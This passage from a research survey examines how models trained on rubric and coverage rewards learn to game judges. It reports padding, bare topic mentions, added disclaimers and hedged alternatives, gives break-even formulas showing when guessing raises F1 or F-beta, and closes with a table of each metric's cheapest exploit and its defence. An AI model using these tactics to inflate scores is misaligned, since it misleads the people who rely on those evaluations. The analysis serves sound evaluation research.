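Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained a similar model on checklists for 130,000 everyday instructions. Only their method improved scores on all five benchmarks in the comparison. The style-corrected score on Arena-Hard, one of the five, rose from 42.8 to 48.4, so longer or more heavily formatted answers don't fully explain the gain.

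The model had little opportunity to exploit the judge because it trained on a fixed set of answer pairs and couldn't keep trying new answers. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To address this, the researchers gave every checklist an extra criterion requiring a direct answer without excessive or off-topic information.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

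Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much of the gain from longer training was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, using automatically generated rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers for evaluation only.

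The two training judges were closer than the labels "strong" and "weak" suggest. On a separate set of answers that human experts had graded, the strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, about the same as the panel members, while the weak judge scored 75 to 76.

This set-up can distinguish the training judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. If the judge and the panel use the same rubric but disagree, the judge has probably made a mistake. If the panel agrees that an answer meets the rubric but graders without the rubric consider it worse, the rubric may have left out something important.

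### Credit for criteria that the answer did not meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, wrong credits grew from 39% to 65% of new credits by weight in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, they stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase in medicine under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

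The 65% applies only to new credits, and the model improved for a while. In medicine, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward rose almost to the end. The share of wrong credits probably grew partly because fewer real improvements were left to credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three groups:

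- **Partial fulfilment (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts some of them. For example, an answer mentions three treatments but explains only one.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or credits a recommendation that lacks the required reason.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea but not the specific claim.

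In most of these cases, the judge failed to detect an omission, the same weakness Fox and colleagues found in judges of clinical notes. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

A slightly less accurate judge can therefore do far more damage in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies of faulty rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause training to stall or collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

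Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper warning sign. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unaided. It tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's reward peaked. Under the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end of training, so it gave no warning of the second failure.

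### A rubric that mostly rewards inclusion

For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the three graders used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model |
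|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers in this run grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, or 2.8 times the original length. In the medical run with the weak judge, they grew to 4.1 times the original length, and overall quality fell more than twice as much. A better judge therefore reduces the loss of quality but doesn't prevent it.

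Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to what the rubrics rewarded. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list facts that belong in an answer, but can't easily foresee every way it might mislead or ramble.

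During training, the model's answers went from meeting 27.6% of presence criteria to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the graders without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe, which suggests that many of the disclaimers added little.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer than other answers to the same prompt (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no relation to length. The researchers didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. They also trained each configuration only once, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown.

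The graders without the rubric weren't neutral either. They were told to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, accurate answer, and their scale for correctness depended on the number of false claims. As answers met more presence criteria, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were false didn't. Much of the fall in correctness may come from answers making more claims rather than less reliable ones, though a patient would still read more false statements. No people compared the two models' answers, so it isn't known how many readers would accept the extra length for the extra coverage.

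### HealthBench

The same pattern appeared in a weaker form on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on its 5,000 medical conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, some with negative points for harmful or unwanted content, and a language model does the grading:

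- HealthBench score = points for all criteria met / total positive points

If the positive criteria are worth 20 points in total, an answer that earns 12 points but loses 4 for an error scores (12 − 4)/20 = 0.40.

HealthBench scores confirmed that training with the weak judge eventually made the model worse. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316.

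However, the higher score again came with a lower overall rating. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, excluding ties, graders with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of HealthBench prompts, while graders without it preferred the original on 57%. The average overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, less than the drop of about one point on the researchers' own prompts.

The two kinds of grading disagreed less often on HealthBench, possibly because absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight there, compared with 8.6% in the training rubrics. But the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria, and its answers to these questions grew by only two thirds, so the smaller disagreement could instead reflect the smaller change in the answers.

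### A correction for length

OpenAI's later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats with clinicians, corrects the score for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for a score between 0 and 1:

- adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

The length correction subtracts 1.47 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for answers below 2,000. This can change which model comes first. In the same report's tests without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.4 before the correction, and 57.8 to 59.1 after it. The two corrections imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100.

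*MeditronFO* (2026) applied the correction to the original HealthBench to check whether further training on medical data had improved several open models. About half of the overall gain remained. Four models still had a significant gain, but two others went from a gain to a significant loss.

The correction is crude because it penalizes useful and useless text equally. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found, using six judges, that answers weren't rewarded simply for being long. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher because they met more criteria, but a model that averaged about 520 characters per answer scored no higher than one that averaged about 230. These answers were all short, and neither model had trained on the rubrics, so the finding may not extend to a model that has learned to write thousands of characters.

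Developers can also tune a system to the length correction. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that combines several AI agents. When the system was told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, its average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789 and its score rose. In the paper's data, answers shorter than 2,000 characters had the lowest scores because they left out required content, so the formula doesn't simply favour the shortest answer.

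### Whether to add the criteria up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation for the decline in quality. When a reward is a sum, an answer can make up for leaving out something essential by including several easy extras. In the example of the feverish baby, an answer that lists the signs of dehydration but never advises urgent care still earns (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.50. If the first two criteria earned points only when both were met, the same answer would earn 0.20.

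The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the summed reward changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The table compares different ways of turning the same rubrics into a reward:

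| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole rubric, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Here it did no better than giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade, which was also the best method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Both methods recovered less than half of the lost appropriateness.

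The researchers' test doesn't rule out length as the cause, though they conclude that it isn't because shortening the answers barely helped. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers about four times as long as the untrained model's, so they were still more than twice as long after a 42% cut. But length alone can't explain the differences between the rewards, because ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and were still more appropriate than the shortened ones.

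Training the model to imitate the sample answers that came with the rubrics was simpler and did best in medicine. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and produced about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. But the model trained this way did worse on GPQA-Diamond and on a medical exam.

With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the gain in writing.

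Graders without a rubric didn't always agree about whether training had done harm. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90%. Whether the trained model is rated worse overall can therefore depend heavily on the grader. The three graders in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed on the direction of the change, but the disagreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna is a reason to want human comparisons as well.

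### Negative criteria and changing rubrics

The one direct test of adding criteria for what an answer should avoid found no benefit. These "pitfall" criteria could help if rubrics fail because they reward too much inclusion, but when Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on full rubrics and another on rubrics without the pitfalls, both scored 37.2% on HealthBench. They suspect the pitfalls were too vague because the model that wrote them had to predict what mistakes would appear in future answers. HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, so it may not have been sensitive enough to show whether the pitfalls made answers more concise or relevant.

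Negative criteria may be easier to write after seeing the mistakes they should penalize. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method for reward models that predict which answer people will prefer. During training, a language model looks for flaws that the highest-scoring answers share, such as inflated length or formulaic openings, and turns them into negative criteria.

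Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, update the whole rubric during training. Their method compares answers from the current model with answers from a reference model and writes new criteria from the differences. It improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights existing criteria in response to the model's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) checks a rubric for defects and repairs them before training starts.

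*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) hides a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, so training reinforces it less. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the models on other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, hiding about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones instead lowered the medical score to 27.0.

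Dropout slowed the decline more than it improved the best model. In science, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 around step 200, well above the later scores with dropout. Stopping then would have worked better than continuing with dropout, but a developer would need the more expensive judge, or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues tested, to know when to stop. Claude also graded by rubric, so the experiment can't show whether dropout made answers more concise or relevant in ways the criteria don't cover.

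## How padding and listing raise a score

Models trained on coverage rubrics wrote much longer answers because extra text could earn points and rarely lost any. Anyone who tunes a system to a coverage score faces the same incentive. Its strength depends on the measure's break-even point. Adding a statement raises the expected score only if the statement's chance of matching the answer key is above that point.

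### The break-even point

Suppose the key has K facts and the output has n statements, m of which each match a different fact. Recall is m/K. Adding a statement can raise m but can't change K, so any statement with a chance of matching another fact raises the expected score under plain recall.

For F1, putting in precision (m/n) and recall (m/K) gives a simpler formula:

- F1 = 2m / (n + K)

A statement with a chance p of matching a new fact adds p to m on average and 1 to n. The expected score becomes 2(m + p) / (n + 1 + K), which is higher than before if:

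- p > m / (n + K) = F1 / 2

The same steps work for F-beta:

- F-beta = (1 + β²)m / (n + β²K)
- p > F-beta / (1 + β²)

In the 10-fact example, the output has 8 statements, 6 of which match:

| Measure | Current score | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0% |
| F3 | 0.61 | 6% |
| F2 | 0.63 | 13% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| F0.5 | 0.71 | 57% |

Adding a guess that has a 40% chance of being right can raise the expected F1 from 0.667 to 0.674, even though the guess is probably wrong. A guess raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so the break-even point is never above 50%. Weak systems gain the most from guessing because their break-even point is lower. At an F1 of 0.20, it is 10%.

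*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if a program labels items as positive or negative using accurate probabilities, the best cut-off is half the highest F1 it can reach. A program with no information about the items does best by labelling them all positive. In AbsenceBench, a model with no idea which 10 of a poem's 100 lines were missing would get an F1 of 0.18 by copying out the whole poem and about 0.17 by copying a random half.

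A system also doesn't need accurate probabilities to use the rule. According to *Optimizing F-measure* (2012), ranking the candidates in the right order is enough, because a developer can find the cut-off by trial. Changing how precision and recall are combined may not help much. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives a cut-off of half the precision for a measure proportional to precision times recall, so that cut-off can't exceed 50% either.

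TREC's character allowance also left the break-even point low. The earlier 800-character response contained three of five vital nuggets and two okay ones. Adding a 200-character sentence to it raises the expected score if the sentence's chance of containing a vital nugget is above about 3% with a β of 5, 8% with a β of 3, or 48% with a β of 1. That helps explain why a program that copied sentences did so well in 2003, when β was 5.

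GAMUT's penalty for contradictions raises the break-even point for guessing well above 50%. In the earlier example, an answer that meets 6 of a tier's 10 checks scores 0.60. Contradicting one of the other four lowers this to 0.36, while a correct guess raises it to 0.70. Guessing therefore improves the expected score only if the guess has more than about a 70% chance of being correct. This threshold changes little with the quality of the answer, from about 65% if no checks are met to 73% if nine are.

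But a guess lowers the score only if it contradicts a check. On the flexible lists that Chen and colleagues use, unlisted items don't affect the score. A model can therefore name as many dishes as possible without lowering its score, and any dish that is on the list can raise it.

### Obvious facts and repetition

The safest padding is a true detail that nobody needs, such as the fact that a biography's subject is a person. If the key doesn't contain the detail, it can't raise recall, and it slightly lowers an ordinary F1. But it raises scores that reward any true statement, including FActScore, F1@K and the precision half of cap F1. Restating a true fact also raises FActScore, but not cap F1, because cap F1's judge lists only distinct statements.

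Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested both tactics directly. They wrote sample biographies full of obvious facts, and others that repeated easy facts or listed alternatives for uncertain ones. They had the open model Mistral-7B produce more of each kind, then trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2, released in 2019, to write them. The last column shows the score after a filter, also called CORE, removed obvious and repeated claims:

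| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition and alternatives | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition and alternatives | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far above ordinary Mistral by stating the obvious. It did badly with repetition, probably because repeating a fact helps only if the model can first produce a true one about the person. FActScore isn't meant to measure coverage. F1@K is, but stating the obvious can raise it too. A GPT-2 biography with 20 obvious claims, 82% of them supported, would have an F1@K of 0.82 with K at 20.

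In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when the filter was used.

### Lists, topics and alternatives

Listing more items can raise a score on measures that reward matches and don't penalize items that fail to match, such as ROUGE recall, nugget recall and GAMUT's flexible lists. It can also raise question-based caption scores, because a caption that mentions more things answers more questions. The added text helps only if it contains something that might match. Jain and colleagues included CapMAS, a method that merges five captions of an image, checks each claim and rewrites the result. Its recall was 0.600, the same as a single caption from the untrained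 model, so merging the captions did not improve recall on those questions.

Naming a topic without making the required claim exploits the judge's errors rather than the scoring formula. For this tactic, p in the break-even rule is the chance that the judge gives credit, deserved or not. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges gave undeserved credit before any training had taught the model to seek it. Compared with the majority of their panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. If a bare mention earned credit a fifth of the time, adding one would raise the expected score under F3 in the 10-fact example but not under F1.

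Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the credits wrongly given during training. They found that 21.1% went to answers that only matched the topic, and 32.9% went to answers that met one part of a criterion but not the other. Lists that were too short accounted for only about 3%.

In the editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this tactic raised the reward. Some judges may be even easier to fool. Jain and colleagues cite *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 study in which language models accepted about 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

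Hedging between alternatives, as in "born in 1931 or 1941", can earn a match if the judge accepts either date. It can also raise a FActScore. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text that says a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails. One statement must be true, so the text scores 50%, which is an improvement for a system whose precision is lower. Their filter keeps the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which is false, so the text scores zero. Their experiment combined hedging with repetition, so it doesn't show how much hedging alone raises the score.

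GAMUT rewards a more useful kind of caution. A model that is sure of a plant's genus but not its species can name the genus for half credit, which raises the example's score from 0.60 to 0.65. If a wrong species counts as a contradiction, naming the species raises the expected score only when the model is more than 85% sure of it.

### Limits and deductions for length

When a text has reached its length cap, adding a guess raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to match than the statement it replaces. But the cap doesn't penalize filling unused space, and it cuts useful detail from answers to broad questions.

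A fixed deduction is more flexible but may be too small to discourage guessing. HealthBench Professional's length correction deducts about 0.3 points for a 100-character sentence. If a rubric has 20 positive points, meeting a one-point criterion adds 5 points to the score. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 6% chance of meeting that criterion.

Density has the opposite problem, because it can penalize a caption for adding useful detail. A caption that answers five questions in 100 tokens averages one answer per 20 tokens. Adding a 25-token sentence would lower its density even if the sentence answered another question. Nugget density, which divides the nuggets covered by the number of sentences, has a similar effect. When Dietz and colleagues removed sentences that failed a nugget check from Crucible's reports, nugget density rose by 11% to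 140%, while recall generally fell.

### Statistical length adjustment

Another approach is to estimate how much length affects the score and subtract the effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark of general answer quality. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues also asked models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how the adjustment changed the win rate for each kind of prompt:

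| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The adjustment uses a logistic regression to predict the judge's preference from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. The researchers then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. Across 38 models, the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for an improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

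This defence created a new exploit. A developer can keep the answers that clearly beat baseline answers of about the same length and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would win far more often at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

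The paper also tested two simpler corrections. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference was harder to exploit in this way, with a gain of 3.6 points. Averaging the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers was much easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points. Neither correction matched Chatbot Arena quite as well as the regression.

The regression assumes that people want to compare answers as if they were equally long. An answer that is longer because it is more complete may therefore lose part of the advantage it earned. The table suggests that some of this advantage survives. After adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored eight points below its standard ones, perhaps because they left out something useful. Claude's detailed answers still scored five points above its standard ones, which could be due to useful detail or to padding that the adjustment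 missed.

### Penalties, filters and hidden keys

Penalties for false statements directly discourage guessing, but they also discourage mentioning uncertain possibilities that are worth knowing, such as a rare diagnosis. If every statement without a match in the key counts as an error, as in the video version of cap F1, the penalties also fall unfairly on true statements that the key omits.

Filtering has a similar drawback. CORE drops claims that follow from general statements about the subject, such as "this person exists", and when one claim implies another, it keeps only one of them. On medical questions, the filter lowered ordinary answers' score on the SAFE metric from 83.4% to 71.3%, a larger drop than for biographies. Some of the claims it removed may have been basic advice that a patient would want.

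Wei and colleagues apply an all-or-nothing rule, which they call a gate, to essential criteria. The gate stops a system from making up for a missing essential with easy extras, but it can also erase the credit for a mostly complete caption. A model that meets each of four essential criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, passes the gate only 66% of the time. The gate also doesn't discourage extra text.

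Hiding the list of nuggets makes it harder to target, but a system can still raise its score by guessing what is on it. Dietz and colleagues raised their nugget recall from 0.27 to 0.33 in a 2025 TREC task, without seeing the list, by improving the nuggets their system wrote for itself. That gain may reflect a real improvement, since predicting what a reader needs to know is part of writing a good report.

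Keeping the judge's prompts secret may matter as much. In the same task, filtering citations with the judge's check raised the team's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all their approaches scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In a different 2025 task, where people checked the citations, their systems scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the automatic score no longer distinguished between the systems.

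Keeping the key secret makes it harder for outsiders to find gaps in it and for developers to learn what their systems omit. A public benchmark could instead change its key, as Rubric Dropout does during training, but scores from different versions would then be hard to compare.

### Separating length from content

An answer that covers nine facts will usually be longer than one that covers six, so even a perfect coverage measure would tend to give longer answers higher scores. A correlation between length and score therefore doesn't prove that a measure rewards padding. Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between length and meeting presence criteria, which could come from padding, from more complete answers, or from both.

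Length can affect a score even when the two are only weakly correlated. The correlation of 0.17 that Wei and colleagues found for one model is small but very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001), and their mix of simple and complicated images may hide a larger effect. The AlpacaEval prompts avoid that problem by using the same instructions each time, but asking for more detail changes the content as well as the length.

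A better experiment would vary length and the number of facts independently. An editor could write four versions of one answer: six facts in 60 words, the same six in 180 words, nine facts in 60 words, and the same nine in 180 words. Readers who don't know the experiment's purpose would confirm which facts each version contains. If the score rises when the same six facts take up more words, the measure rewards padding. If it rises only with the number of facts, its correlation with length is harmless.

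*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) runs a simpler test of this kind on summaries. It adds phrases with no factual content and compares each altered summary's score with the original's, so any rise must come from the added wording. To find phrases to add, the researchers looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries. They also tried adding a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

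Tests like these cover only the kinds of padding an editor thinks of, and a model in training may discover others. An evaluator could take the trained model's long answers, remove everything that meets no criterion in the rubric, and ask people whether they prefer the shorter versions. If they do, the removed text was padding, but if they prefer the originals, the rubric missed something useful.

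The table lists the cheapest exploit for each type of measure and a defence against it:

| Measure | Cheapest exploit | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE recall or nugget recall | List every candidate | Cap the length |
| F-beta with a high beta | Add guesses with a small chance of matching | Lower beta |
| F1 | Add guesses whose chance exceeds half the current score | Penalize errors more heavily |
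| FActScore | State and repeat obvious facts | Filter the claims and measure recall too |
| F1@K | Add obvious facts until there are K | Use an answer key for each question |
| Cap F1 | Add safe details that no transcript contradicts | Report recall separately |
| CapProbe's Overall Accuracy | Describe everything at length | Report density as well |
| Density | State one or two facts and stop | Report coverage as well |
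| GAMUT | Add list entries that no check covers | Check the precision of the whole answer |
| Summed rubric reward | Mention the topic of each criterion | Use a stricter judge and a gate for essentials |
| Length-adjusted win rate | Cut short the answers that would lose | Limit the size of the adjustment |
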